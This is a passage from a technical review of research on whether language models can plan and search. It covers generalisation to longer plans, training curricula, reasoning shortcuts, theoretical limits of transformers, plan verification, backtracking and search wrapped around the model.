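| Llama 3.2 3B, arithmetic | 1–5 steps | 98% at 5 steps | 10 steps | 94% | 96% |

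The 93% for the planning domains rests on the most generous assumption, that every problem in the training range needed 3 steps and every long one needed 32. The actual figure was 34.8%, so a constant risk of error cannot explain the fall. Only the larger Llama model declined about as slowly as the calculation predicts.

### Plans longer than any in training

Huang and colleagues' model was nearly perfect on new problems of familiar length in all eight domains. On longer problems, it solved 66% in Childsnack, about half in Satellite and Grippers, 14% in Logistics and 13.5% in Blocksworld. In Childsnack, the model handled the children's allergies correctly, but when there were more children than in its training problems, it often left some of them out of the plan.

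To test whether length itself was the obstacle, Huang and colleagues gave the model the first 15 correct actions of each long plan and asked it to finish, so that the remaining part was no longer than the plans it had trained on. The version that had learned to note the state and the number of steps left beside each action improved most, from 23.8% to 54.2% success. This supports the idea of a procedure with a limited range. But the hint also removed 15 chances to make a mistake, and nearly half of the plans still failed, perhaps because the model had to work out from the list of actions where all the objects now were.

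Training the model to count the remaining steps, by itself, reduced the share of long problems it solved from 35.0% to 12.1%. It then tended to predict counts within the range of plan lengths in its training data.

Huang and colleagues also trained the model to mark its own mistakes. It flagged 98% of its wrong steps, but this did not help it find the right ones, and it solved slightly fewer long problems than before.

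The results on unfamiliar domains look more like memorisation. The model solved none of the problems in two new domains, Hanoi and Storage, or in obfuscated versions of Blocksworld and Logistics. On obfuscated problems, it often wrote actions from its training domains that had nothing to do with the prompt. Shuffling the sentences in the training problems raised the share of plans in the new domains with only legal actions from 20% to 76%, but still none reached the goal.

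Training on some of the harder problems helped a little. Huang and colleagues trained the model on a tenth of the long problems, rewarding valid plans and giving partial credit for matching a stretch of a correct plan. It then solved 41.5% of the remaining nine-tenths, up from 34.8%. With ordinary fine-tuning on the same problems, it solved 37.7%. The reward-trained model solved 12.5% of the problems in the two new domains.

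### Blocks, disks and cubes

In Mannem and colleagues' Blocksworld test, T5-small solved more than 93% of puzzles up to size 7, 84% at sizes 8 and 9, and 75% at size 10. We would expect this gradual decline from a rule that works less reliably outside its training range. GPT-2 solved only 21% to 25% of puzzles within the training range and none beyond it. Within the range it mostly failed by going in loops, but on larger puzzles more than nine in ten of its failures were illegal moves, so even its ability to follow the rules did not carry over. Mannem and colleagues attribute the difference between the networks to T5 reading the current state and the goal together, while GPT-2 reads the state before it has seen the goal.

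The networks never learned the other three puzzles, so their results on them are weak evidence about generalisation. T5 solved one of nine Tower of Hanoi puzzles within the training range (11.1%), the one with a single disk, and none beyond it. Both networks got 1.1% on Checker Jumping in range and 0.1% beyond it, solving only puzzles that started in the goal position. Neither solved any River Crossing puzzle. The Hanoi data also included only 42 puzzles at sizes 1 to 7.

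Wang and colleagues could set the difficulty of the Rubik's Cube by choosing how many random turns to scramble it with. The model saw the cube after every move, so it did not have to track the pieces itself.

| Trained on | 1 turn | 2 turns | 3 turns | 4 turns | 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 100% | 33% | 31% | 13% | 12% |
| 2 turns | | 96% | 43% | 35% | 19% |
| 3 turns | | | 90% | 58% | 45% |

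Before training, the model had solved only 4% of the cubes scrambled with three turns, so the 45% at five turns is a real gain. Wang and colleagues present it as successful generalisation. Yet one extra turn lowers the success rate by between 32 and 67 percentage points, and some of the cubes it still solves may be easier than their number of turns suggests, since two random turns can cancel each other out.

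### Easy problems first, or in any order

Mordig and colleagues tested whether training on easy problems before hard ones helps six small language models. They compared this order with random order, hard-to-easy order and mixtures, always with the same amount of training, and found no consistent difference. On arithmetic chains of 11 to 18 steps, Llama 3.2 3B scored 87% with both random and easy-to-hard order, while the 1B version scored 27% with random order and 28% with easy problems first.

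Mordig and colleagues suggest that training order would matter less if models learn surface patterns instead of logical rules. The result also fits real rule learning, because every model saw the easy problems at some point. The gains from training are more informative. Llama 3.2 3B solved 44% of those long chains before training, and training on chains of at most five steps doubled that. Because the model had never trained on chains that long, memorising whole solutions cannot explain the improvement. The same training raised the 1B model from 3% to 27%, so how well a skill extends to longer chains also depends on the model.

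In a second kind of word problem, the model has to combine many quantities at once. The training problems had 2 to 10 quantities, and the harder ones had 11 to 19. After training, Llama 3.2 1B solved 94% of problems with 10 quantities, 93% with 11 and 53% with 16 or more, compared with 4%, 2% and 0% before training.

The method of training made a larger difference than the order. Rewarding correct final answers generally improved accuracy on the harder problems, while fine-tuning on worked solutions sometimes left models less accurate on them than before. This happened on the problems that combine many quantities and on Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie. The models trained on Knights and Knaves puzzles with 3 to 6 characters and were tested on puzzles with 7 to 10. Worked solutions may teach a model to produce answers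 of a particular form, which hurts accuracy when a problem needs a different form.

### A good strategy that disappears on harder problems

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, November 2026) describes a failure that accuracy figures alone would not reveal. Pang and Wang gave Qwen2.5-7B the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, along with an output, and asked for several inputs that produce that output. Suppose the function replaces each digit with its difference from the next one, comparing the last digit with the first, and the output is 22. A solver can work out that the two digits must differ by 2 and write down 20, 31 and 42. Pang and Wang call this derivation. The alternative is enumeration, which means guessing whole strings and checking them. The number of possible strings grows from 100 with two digits to ten billion with ten.

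The researchers rewarded the model for correct answers to problems with two inputs to find and outputs of four to six digits. On new functions of the same kind, it reached about 90% accuracy and used derivation in 85% of its answers. When it had to find three to six inputs instead of two, accuracy stayed above 80%.

Accuracy fell to 6% on functions whose output is one digit longer or shorter than the input, which never happened in training. The share of answers that used derivation also dropped below half on these functions and on outputs of six to ten digits. In most of the failures, the model kept guessing until it hit its token limit. Pang and Wang had another language model label the method used in each answer, and its labels agreed with their own on 96 of 100 answers.

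This model had learned the better method and used it reliably on easy problems. To see when it abandoned that method, researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the model's choice of method from its internal activity. Even before the model had written any reasoning, the classifier predicted the choice significantly better than would be possible from the function and test set alone. The model therefore seems to have chosen a method partly from how the prompt looked, before analysing the function. If so, it relied on a memorised pattern to choose its method, even though the method itself is a real procedure.

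Pang and Wang then made half of the training tasks use functions where each output has exactly one input. Guessing rarely succeeds on these functions, so the rewards favour derivation more clearly. Accuracy within the training range stayed the same. On the length-changing functions, the share of answers that used derivation rose from 48% to 93% and accuracy rose from 5% to 22%, averaged over three runs. Adding more varied functions of the original kind did not have this effect.

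The model's accuracy was only 22% even when it almost always used the better method, so the loss of strategy explains only part of the collapse. Many of the remaining errors were arithmetic slips or unfinished chains of deduction. Training with three one-input tasks for every ordinary one led to even more derivation but lower accuracy, because the model had less practice at finding several answers. Pang and Wang also deliberately chose a model at the edge of its ability. Qwen3-4B reached 98% accuracy after 20 training steps, which left them little to study, so stronger models may show the effect only on harder problems, if at all.

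### Shortcuts in written reasoning

Two models can also be equally accurate on easy problems for different reasons. Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, trained five versions of one small network from scratch. In each problem, the network was given statements of the form "A is B" and had to choose which of two candidates a starting item leads to. The training problems needed chains of 3 to 6 statements, and the harder test problems needed 7 to 12.

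Of the five versions, one answered immediately, one wrote out the chain of statements first, and one inserted six meaningless pause tokens before answering. The other two used latent reasoning, which means that instead of writing words, they fed their own internal output back in as the next input six times and then answered. All five did well on the easy problems, although the version that answered immediately was less consistent. On longer chains, the latent versions were the most accurate and the one that wrote out its reasoning was the least accurate.

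Cheng and Zhang found out why by editing problems without changing their answers. In the training data, the correct candidate tended to appear at the end of fewer statements than the wrong one. When they moved one or two irrelevant statements to reverse this, the accuracy of the immediate and pause-token versions changed sharply. The written-reasoning version used a different shortcut, picking its first step largely by how many statements led into and out of each option, whether or not that option led to the answer. Neither edit had much effect on the latent versions. These tests separate the two explanations well because they change only the misleading clue and keep the chain the same length.

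They then looked for a procedure inside the latent version that has to answer from its internal steps alone, without rereading the problem. They made pairs of problems by swapping the destinations of two links, one on the correct chain and one at the same depth on the wrong chain, which reverses the answer. Copying the internal state from one problem into the other partway through could flip the answer. When the swap was near the start of the chains, copying an early state was enough, but a deeper swap required a later state. We would expect this pattern if the network searches outward from the starting item, covering more of the chain with each step. Eight of the network's 20 components were enough to reproduce its choices on 91% of the longer problems, compared with 56% for eight components picked at random.

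The results are weaker evidence about written reasoning in large models. They come from a four-layer network that learned to copy the shortest proofs, whereas reasoning models learn from rewards and can explore and backtrack. The longer problems also came from a different generator, which builds two matching chains and so probably removes the misleading clues, so some of the drop may come from losing a shortcut rather than from the extra depth. Feeding a network's output back into itself does not guarantee success either, since the looped transformers of Liang, Jin and Pan got worse as their chains grew.

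### Training at the edge of ability

If a model can solve only problems slightly beyond those it trained on, one remedy is to keep extending the range of training problems. *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues, 2026) does this with programs that generate puzzles at any chosen level of difficulty. The model tries each problem *n* times. If *s* attempts succeed, the problem scores 1 − *s*/*n*, or zero if none succeed. With eight attempts, a problem solved once scores 0.875 and one solved seven times scores 0.125. Training concentrates on levels with high scores and finds new levels by making small random changes to those.

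The table compares this with the best of the other ways of choosing problems that they tried on each task.

| Task | Frontier learning | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 71.8% | 33.3% |
| Largest island on a grid | 73.7% | 52.0% |
| Countdown (reach a target number by arithmetic) | 50.9% | 44.7% |
| Sokoban | 45.2% | 41.1% |

The gains in the dice task came from the harder levels. Frontier learning reached 72.6% on hard levels and 20.7% on extra-hard ones, where the main alternatives stayed below 5.5%. A version that added random new levels but did not adjust existing ones scored only 33.5% overall, so most of the gain came from gradually moving outward from existing levels.

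Unlike the tests on longer plans and deeper scrambles, Faro and colleagues' test let the model practise on neighbouring levels that were just as hard as the test levels, which were kept out of training. The results show that the right practice can widen the range of problems a model can solve, but not that the model can go far beyond what it practised.

*PlanningBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports transfer to tasks less like the training problems. Models rewarded for solving generated scheduling, staffing and routing problems improved on two travel-planning benchmarks outside the training data and on tests of following instructions. The training problems also included travel plans, so part of the travel-planning gain may come from resemblance to the training data.

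In Sokoban, frontier learning helped mostly on the easier levels. The harder ones gave the model little to learn from because the scoring rule gives zero to a level the model never solves, just as it does to one it has mastered. The method therefore has nothing to reward until an attempt succeeds.

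## Can a language model search inside its own reasoning?

Sokoban and the 8-puzzle can't be solved by repeating a simple method, so a solver has to try alternatives, notice which ones fail and go back to an earlier choice. A model solving them directly can do this only in the internal computation that produces each token and in the text it writes before its answer. Theorists have recently proved a good deal about what is possible in each.

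### What a fixed number of layers allows

A transformer produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position can combine information from other positions with its own. A model that answers immediately can therefore carry out only a limited number of steps that each need the result of the one before, and the limit is the same for easy and hard problems. If the model writes a token before answering, it gets another pass through all its layers and can read that token as a stored result.

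The usual test case is graph reachability. A graph is a set of points connected by arrows, and the task is to decide whether a route leads from one point to another. This is planning in its most basic form, with points as states and arrows as actions. If arrows run from A to B, B to C and C to D, a model that follows one arrow per layer needs three layers to find that D is reachable from A.

A layer can extend the search by more than one step. Once every point has a record of what it can reach in two steps, the next layer can join two such records into one that covers four steps, and the layer after that can cover eight. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, use this doubling to build a transformer with *k* layers that can determine, before each move, whether the target is within 1 + 2^(*k* − 3) moves. With five layers it can search 5 moves ahead, and with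 ten layers it can search 129.

The construction has two conditions that language models do not meet. Every position must be able to read later text as well as earlier text, and the network's width must grow in proportion to the number of points. The 8-puzzle has 181,440 solvable arrangements, so a network of this kind would need a width of at least that number. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them.

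In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), Amiri, Huang and colleagues trained small transformers to decide whether one point in a random graph could be reached from another. The graphs had 5 to 35 points. Transformers that had to answer immediately did no better than chance on all but the smallest graphs, while those that first wrote out a search answered correctly at every size.

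### How much a model has to write

Amiri and colleagues also proved how long that written search must be. They started with a simpler problem called parity, which is to determine whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so a solver must read every bit.

Parity can be turned into a reachability problem. The graph has one row of points for "even so far" and another for "odd so far". For each 0 in the string, arrows continue along the same row, and for each 1, they cross to the other row. The route that starts in the "even" row ends in the row that gives the answer. A model that can decide reachability in every graph can therefore also compute parity.

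The proof uses hard attention, a simplified model in which each attention head reads exactly one earlier position. If the chain of thought is much shorter than the input, fixing a fraction of the input bits can determine which position every head reads, and fixing a few more can determine every token the model writes. This also determines the answer, even though most of the bits are still free to change. That is impossible for parity, so the chain of thought has to grow at least in proportion to the input. For reachability, Amiri and colleagues get a minimum length proportional to the number of arrows times the number of digits in a point's label. Writing out a breadth-first search achieves it.

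The result applies to the worst graphs, not typical ones, and assumes that the numbers of layers and heads stay fixed as inputs grow. It also simplifies attention, which in real models spreads over many positions at once. It is not known whether a more realistic model would allow much shorter chains that networks can learn. Still, the available measurements agree with the theory. On parity strings of up to 500 bits, small networks succeeded when they wrote every running total or about every third one, but not when they skipped more. Filler text helped far less than real steps. The chains written by DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini grew at least in proportion to the input.

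These bounds apply to graphs listed in the prompt. A planning problem gives only the rules, and the graph they generate is usually much larger. In the 8-puzzle, the player has two moves when the empty square is in a corner, three when it is at an edge and four when it is in the centre. Across all reachable positions, this adds up to 483,840 arrows. At one token per arrow, a complete search would take over six times the 75,000 tokens that GPT-5-Thinking used on average for the puzzles it solved with feedback. A model that searches in writing must limit itself to a small part of such a graph, so it needs some way of telling which moves are promising.

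### A depth-first search in writing

Depth-first search is the easiest search to write as text because it follows one path at a time. It moves to a point it has not yet visited, and when there is none, it backtracks, or returns to the point it came from. Suppose the arrows are A to B, A to C, B to D, C to D, C to E and D to A. The search starts at A and looks for E.

| Step | Current point | Visited | Unvisited neighbours | Next move |
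|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B, C | Forward to B |
| 2 | B | A, B | D | Forward to D |
| 3 | D | A, B, D | None | Back to B |
| 4 | B | A, B, D | None | Back to A |
| 5 | A | A, B, D | C | Forward to C |
| 6 | C | A, B, C, D | E | Forward to E, the target |

The written trace can be as short as "A B D B A C E". The other columns never appear in the text, so at every step the model has to recompute which points it has visited and where it came from. If it got the visited points wrong, it could follow the arrow from D to A and loop.

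Ma and Sojoudi show that a two-layer transformer can do this exactly. The prompt lists each arrow as a start token followed by an end token. The first layer copies the previous token into each token, so each arrow's end token also carries its start, and each point in the trace also carries the point before it.

The second layer has two attention heads. The forward head adds a score *c*₁ to every point that the current point leads to, and subtracts *c*₁ from a point each time it appears in the trace. The backtracking head attends to the moves into and out of the current point. It gives a smaller score *c*₂ to the point from which the search first reached the current point, while the scores from each completed trip to a neighbour and back cancel out.

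At step 4, the search is at B for the second time. D gains *c*₁ because B leads to it and loses *c*₁ because it is already in the trace, so its score is zero. In the other head, the moves to D and back cancel out, which leaves A with the highest score, *c*₂. At step 5, C gets the full *c*₁ because it is not yet in the trace. Because *c*₁ is larger than *c*₂, the network goes back only when it has nothing new to try.

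### What the November 2026 theorems prove

The network just described needs a size (heads times width times bits of precision) that grows slightly faster than the number of points *N*. Ma and Sojoudi also prove that a one-layer network needs a size that grows with the number of arrows, which can be close to *N*². With one layer, the token for an arrow's end contains no information about where the arrow began, so the network would have to pass on information about all the arrows at once. Both networks have about *N*² weights, so the comparison concerns only how much information one layer can deliver.

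The two-layer guarantee covers every graph with *N* points and every partial trace of a correct depth-first search. It doesn't cover traces that already contain a wrong move, so it doesn't address how errors accumulate over long answers.

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that the second layer learns this method through training, and that the trained network then works on graphs it has never seen. They assume that the first layer is fixed in advance, as are the parts of the second layer that determine what each head writes, so training adjusts only where the heads attend. They also assume that all the training examples come from one graph with its points relabelled in every possible way, that the weights start from particular small values, and that training proceeds in infinitely small steps.

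They also trained such a network on 16 points in the ordinary way and compared it with the theory, using 64,325 search positions from 300 random graphs. The network got most positions right early in training, but those where the current point also has an arrow back to the point it came from took about 500 times as long. In those positions both heads favour going back, and the forward head takes a long time to outweigh them.

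Every point has its own slots in the network, so a network trained on 16 points cannot represent a graph with 17. The theorem therefore does not cover larger problems, where language models have the most trouble. Ma and Sojoudi also note that large models seem to search approximately, using rules of thumb, whereas the procedure in their paper is exact.

### Checking long plans

Searching for a plan also requires knowing which moves are legal in the current state. Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, ask whether a transformer trained to check short plans can learn to check longer ones. Given a start state, a plan and a goal, the network must classify the plan as valid or invalid. Whether it can learn to do this for longer plans depends on what kind of effects the actions have.

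In Blocksworld, every action changes every fact in its list of effects. For example, unstacking a block always changes the robot hand from empty to full. Sarrof and colleagues call such domains well-formed, and in them a network can tell whether a fact holds by counting. In the six-step plan for the three-block problem, the hand starts empty, which counts as 1. Steps 1 and 3 fill the hand and subtract one each, while steps 2 and 4 empty it and add one each. The count before step 5 is therefore 1, so the hand is empty and picking up A is legal. The same method works for a plan of a thousand steps.

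Counting fails when an action can have no effect. Suppose a robot can add a red ball to a bag that already has one, and removing red empties the bag of red balls. After "add, add, remove", the number of adds minus removes is 1, but the bag has no red ball. The network has to find the last action that affected the fact. Lights Out, a game in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbours on or off, is harder still. Whether a light is on depends on whether an odd or even number of presses affected it, so this is another parity problem.

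| Kind of domain | How to tell whether a fact holds | Can a transformer learn to check longer plans? |
|---|---|---|
| Actions never make a fact false | See whether any action made it true | Yes |
| Well-formed | Count the changes | Yes |
| Actions may have no effect | Find the last relevant action | Not in general |
| Effects depend on the current state | May require parity | Not in general |

The positive answers also cover plans with more objects than the training plans had, but they assume an idealised learner. Among networks whose rules depend only on relative positions and labels, this learner picks the simplest one that gives the right answer on every input up to half the target length. Ordinary training is not guaranteed to find that network.

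Sarrof and colleagues trained networks with the GPT-2 design to check plans of 11 to 100 actions, then tested them on plans of 101 to 200. Accuracy stayed high in the well-formed domains, fell with length in the coloured-ball domain with ineffective actions, and was at chance in Lights Out. When they rewrote Lights Out so that each combination of lights had its own action, the network checked long plans perfectly. In that version, pressing a corner light becomes eight different actions, each with a name that shows the state it requires.

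Many benchmarks are on the favourable side of this line. For 70% of the domains in the 2023 planning competition's learning track, the problem generators can produce only well-formed problems. The theorems therefore don't explain why a model loses track of a long Blocksworld plan. They also concern checking a given plan, which is much easier than finding one.

### Correct rules in a network that fails

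The networks did worse in a study of a similar question. In *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025) trained transformers on sequences of actions in five domains. The transformers had to predict whether each next action was legal. They were given the facts at the start and tested on the facts at the end, but did not see the states in between.

Training sequences had at most 50 actions (200 in the maze domain), and test sequences had up to 200 (400 in the maze). A sequence counted as correct only if the network judged every action correctly. The table compares a standard transformer, one with rotary position encoding (which records how far apart tokens are), and one with stick-breaking attention, which concentrates on the most recent relevant token.

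| Domain | Standard | Rotary | Stick-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24% | 36% | 99.8% |
| Ferry | 26% | 53% | 99.9% |
| Sliding tiles | 25% | 40% | 99.7% |
| Maze | 51% | 58% | 96% |
| Logistics | 28% | 41% | 99% |

The standard network seems to have failed on almost every sequence longer than those in its training data. Test lengths were spread evenly from zero to the maximum, so about a quarter of the test sequences, or half in the maze task, were no longer than the training ones. The network got roughly those proportions right.

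Núñez-Molina and colleagues then extracted the rules of each domain from the same networks. At each point in the training sequences, they had the network predict whether each possible fact held, using special actions that are legal only if the fact is true. This gave an estimated state before and after each action. They counted a fact as a precondition if it held at least 95% of the times the action occurred, and as an effect if the action usually changed it. An ordinary search planner using these rules solved all the test problems in four domains and 98% in the maze, whichever network the rules came from. When they extracted rules from the long sequences instead, the planner solved almost none of the problems with the standard network's rules.

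So the networks contained the right information about what each action does but could not apply it repeatedly. The extraction procedure removed occasional mistakes by taking a majority over many sequences. These networks were small and trained from scratch on a fixed set of objects, and nobody knows whether the same is true of a large language model that loses count in Sokoban.

The Blocksworld result seems to conflict with the theorem that transformers can learn to check long plans in well-formed domains. The theorem assumes an idealised learner, which may explain the difference. Sarrof and colleagues recommend shifting position numbers at random during training, so that a network is also trained on numbers that would otherwise appear only in longer plans. Without something like this, a network can rely on where in the sequence an action occurs. Stick-breaking attention drops position numbers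 and attends to the last relevant action, which is also the method that domains with ineffective actions require.

### When the history gets in the way

Writing out a search adds another difficulty, because the text fills up with branches the model has abandoned. *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* (Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) isolates two ways this causes mistakes. One is that the facts the model needs are scattered. To decide whether it has visited every branch at a point in a depth-first tree search, a model must find each earlier visit in the trace. If it finds each with probability *r*, it finds all *k* with probability *r*^*k*. With *r* at 99%, that is 96% for 4 branches and 72% for 32. The network's accuracy followed this curve closely, and listing the visited branches again at each step fixed the problem.

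The second mistake remained even when each step contained a full description of the state. Whether to backtrack should depend only on that state. In 3-SAT, a solver has to go back once its variable values violate a clause, however it arrived at them. Yet transformers trained on complete records of such searches gave different answers for the same state when the steps leading to it differed. A very small network that saw only the state solved nearly all the 3-SAT problems.

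Phua and colleagues' remedy is a mask that stops each step from reading earlier steps but leaves the original problem visible, so identical states always get identical decisions. They tested it on 3-SAT, graph colouring, Blocksworld and parsing, and found nothing else that worked as well. But a separate program worked out the consequences of each choice and wrote down the state, so the network only had to recognise contradictions already present in it. Recognising a dead end before any contradiction appears, as a Sokoban player must, is much harder, and their work does not solve it.

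### Backtracking or starting again

If long traces cause these problems, it might be better to make several short attempts. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on Countdown and Sudoku. The researchers trained one small model on complete records of depth-first searches, including the mistakes, and another on correct solutions only. The first wrote one long search, while the second made many independent attempts and a program counted the puzzle as solved if any was right. Both models had the same computing budget, but the second method isn't direct inference because it relies on the program to check its answers.

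Writing out a long search takes a lot of computation, because each new token has to attend to all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a trace roughly quadruples the computation used for attention.

Independent attempts worked better than backtracking on Countdown but worse on Sudoku. The Countdown problems had four numbers, which leaves 6 × 4 choices for the first operation, 3 × 4 for the second and 4 for the last, or 1,152 possible paths. With so few paths, a few good guesses are often enough. The Sudoku boards had about 60 empty cells, and one wrong digit ruins an attempt, so it is better to repair an attempt than to discard it.

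The model's performance also depended on the quality of the searches it learned from. The depth-first program solved only 57% of the Countdown problems, and the model copied its search patterns, including its detours. Making the model larger did not help. A version trained on records that left out one step of each search did about as well as independent attempts. The full records had apparently taught the model to write out work it could do internally.

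Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, changed how the two models compared. Afterward, the backtracking model solved nearly 70% of the Countdown problems, more than the program it had learned from. The other model solved just over 40% on its first try, but its attempts lost the variety that had made sampling many of them useful. Qin and colleagues used models of at most 144 million parameters, trained only on these games, so the exact point where one model overtakes the other is weak evidence about large models. Still, the result suggests why models trained with rewards to reason can improve on the searches in their training data.

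Models can also learn to backtrack from their own failures. In *Search, Fail, Recover*, Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026) let a small model explore partial solutions while a checker marks the branches that fail. Each failed branch becomes a training example that teaches the model to return to the last point that could still lead to a solution. They compared this with training on correct solutions alone.

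The gain was largest, at 72.7 percentage points, on graphs where the model sees only the arrows leaving its current point and so can't avoid dead ends. It was 17 or 18 points on 4×4 Sudoku and 13 on Blocksworld with 3 to 12 blocks. When the model backtracks, the program running it deletes the failed branch and can leave a short note about what went wrong. The model therefore never has to read its abandoned work, which avoids the confusion that Phua and colleagues found but puts part of the search's memory outside the model.

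### Learning from A* search

A model that searches in writing also needs a way to choose which step to try next. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (Opedal, Re and colleagues, 2026) takes its method from A* search. Its problems give facts and rules in English and ask for a proof of a conclusion. The A* cost so far is the depth of a fact's own proof, and the heuristic estimates the distance left to the goal.

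They first trained small Llama 3.2 models to imitate written records of these searches, then used reinforcement learning. A proof with a single invalid step counted as wrong. The 3-billion-parameter model went from almost no correct proofs to as many as 93.5% on ProofWriter, a standard set of such problems. DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model, got 79.6% with examples in its prompt. Only the small model had been trained on this kind of problem, so the comparison mainly shows how much specialised training helps.

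Rewarding only correctness gave the highest accuracy. Rewards based on the A* search led to proofs with fewer unnecessary steps but lower accuracy. Opedal and colleagues also found that on problems with many possible derivations, models learned better from searches guided by an imperfect estimate of the remaining distance than from searches guided by the exact distance. One possible reason is that a search with a perfect estimate makes no detours, so its record contains no examples of recovering from a bad choice.

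### Two planning abilities

The studies above used networks built or trained for the purpose. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead studied general-purpose open models, including Qwen3.5 in five sizes from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, Qwen3.8 27B, three sizes of Gemma 4 and two of Granite 3.3. It used ACPBench Hard, a benchmark that breaks planning into eight kinds of question with 130 problems each. Some questions are local, such as which actions are legal now or what the state will be after an action. Others concern the whole space of states, such as what can ever become true (reachability) or which facts every plan must make true at some point (landmarks). In the three-block problem, "the hand holds C" is a landmark, because A has to move and C is sitting on it.

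The researchers borrowed a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)),

with θ for the model's ability and *b* for the question's difficulty. If planning is a single ability, one θ per model should explain all the results. The alternative gives each model two abilities and each question two difficulties, and multiplies the two probabilities:

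σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂).

A model with a 90% chance of getting one part right and a 10% chance on the other gets both right only 9% of the time, so the stronger part cannot make up for the weaker one.

The two-ability version fitted slightly better than the alternatives after a penalty for its extra parameters. It correctly predicted 86.1% of the answers that the researchers had held back, compared with 84.7% for the single-ability version. Local questions depended mostly on the first ability, which rose with model size and with written reasoning. Reachability and landmark questions depended mostly on the second, which hardly changed.

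Giving the models somewhere to keep notes did not help most of them either. In one test, each model ran inside an agent program and kept four files listing states still to explore, states visited, dead ends and candidate answers. These files should have supplied the memory that a written search lacks. Seven of the eight models for which the setup worked did no better overall than with ordinary written reasoning, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the bookkeeping was a burden for models of this size.

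The next table shows three conditions for Qwen3.5-27B. In the second, the prompt included a complete and correct listing of the relevant states. In the third, the model wrote a program to produce this listing.

| Question | Written reasoning | Listing supplied | Own program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this plan valid? | 93.1% | 94.6% | 55.4% |
| What is the state after these actions? | 76.2% | 74.6% | 13.1% |
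| Which actions are legal now? | 39.2% | 43.8% | 27.7% |
| Which facts can be reached? | 56.9% | 70.0% | 35.4% |
| Which facts are landmarks? | 53.8% | 52.3% | 22.3% |
| Which actions can be reached? | 6.9% | 10.0% | 7.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the model can read an enumeration of the states but cannot produce one. The results for reachable facts support this, but those for landmarks don't, because the listing made no difference there. The result in the last row also barely changed. The programs usually failed because the model had described the problem incorrectly, and whenever a program's listing was right, the answer was too. Listing the legal actions, a local question, was harder for this model than two of the three global ones.

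The format of the question also affects the results. Across the models, accuracy on reachable actions was about 3% when they had to write the answer and 63% when they only had to say yes or no to a suggested one. Random guessing would score about 50% on the yes-or-no questions.

Huang and colleagues tested models with up to 27 billion parameters, but no proprietary systems such as GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The second ability may therefore be flat only in small and medium models. The results of Corrêa and colleagues still loosely fit the pattern, with high scores in repetitive domains such as Childsnack and low scores in Sokoban.

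### Does writing from left to right get in the way?

A standard language model adds one token at a time and cannot change what it has written. It can write a correction, but the mistake stays in the text. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Blackboard Intelligence Can Surpass Autoregressive on Globally Constrained Problems*, argue that this makes some problems unnecessarily hard. They also argue that training a model to predict the next token gives it no direct signal of whether a partial answer can still be completed.

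Jeon and colleagues instead use a diffusion language model, which starts with an answer made up entirely of blanks and fills them in any order. A program can blank out any part again. At each stage the model gives probabilities for every remaining blank, and the mean confidence is the average of the highest probability for each one. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that when it is high, the typical completion of the partial answer doesn't break many more constraints than the best one. In tests, mean confidence rose smoothly towards 1 on the puzzles the model solved, and often dropped after a wrong entry on those it failed. Their procedure, Blackboard, uses mean confidence to decide what to fill in and what to erase.

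One of their tests was ZebraLogic-Hard, a set of 500 logic-grid puzzles on which a solver ran into many contradictions. In a typical puzzle of this kind, the owners of a row of houses differ in nationality, pet and favourite drink, and the clues fit exactly one arrangement. Their diffusion model, LLaDA-8B, solved 90.4% of the puzzles, more than GPT-5.4, a much larger reasoning model. It also found the best schedule in 80.2% of job-shop problems, in which jobs compete for machines, and again beat the frontier models tested.

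Jeon and colleagues had fine-tuned LLaDA on 30,000 puzzles of this kind. GPT-5.4 had no such preparation, so we cannot attribute LLaDA's lead to its writing order alone.

Two other comparisons are more useful. The same fine-tuned LLaDA did worse with its standard way of filling in blanks than with Blackboard, so the ability to judge and revise a partial answer did help. Llama 3.1 8B, a left-to-right model of the same size, reached only 35.0% when it kept more candidate answers in parallel, and 36.6% when a checker pointed out its errors and let it try again. The gap between the two models is large, but they also learned from different data before fine-tuning, and neither score shows how a left-to-right model would do after training with rewards to reason at length.

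A language model can search while writing from left to right, since Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer network backtracks perfectly without erasing anything. But search takes more work this way, because the model has to work out the current state from a growing record of moves and abandoned branches. Measuring the effect of writing order would require giving a left-to-right reasoning model the same 30,000 puzzles.

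## Does running a search around the model solve the hard problems?

An outside program can take over the bookkeeping that makes written search error-prone. It stores the states, works out the result of each move and calls the model many times on one instance to suggest or judge moves. The best-known methods are Tree of Thoughts, the generate-and-check loop and Monte Carlo tree search. Each needs a way to decide which plans to keep, and its success depends largely on how good those decisions are.

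### Tree of Thoughts

Yao and colleagues introduced Tree of Thoughts in 2023. The usual version builds plans in rounds:

1. The program asks the model for a few ways to continue each partial plan it holds.
2. It asks the model to score every extended plan, for example from 0 to 10.
3. It keeps the few plans with the highest scores and deletes the rest.

The model supplies the moves and the scores. The program sorts the plans, and in some versions it also lists the legal moves and updates the state. It never returns to a plan it has deleted, so one bad score can make the search fail.

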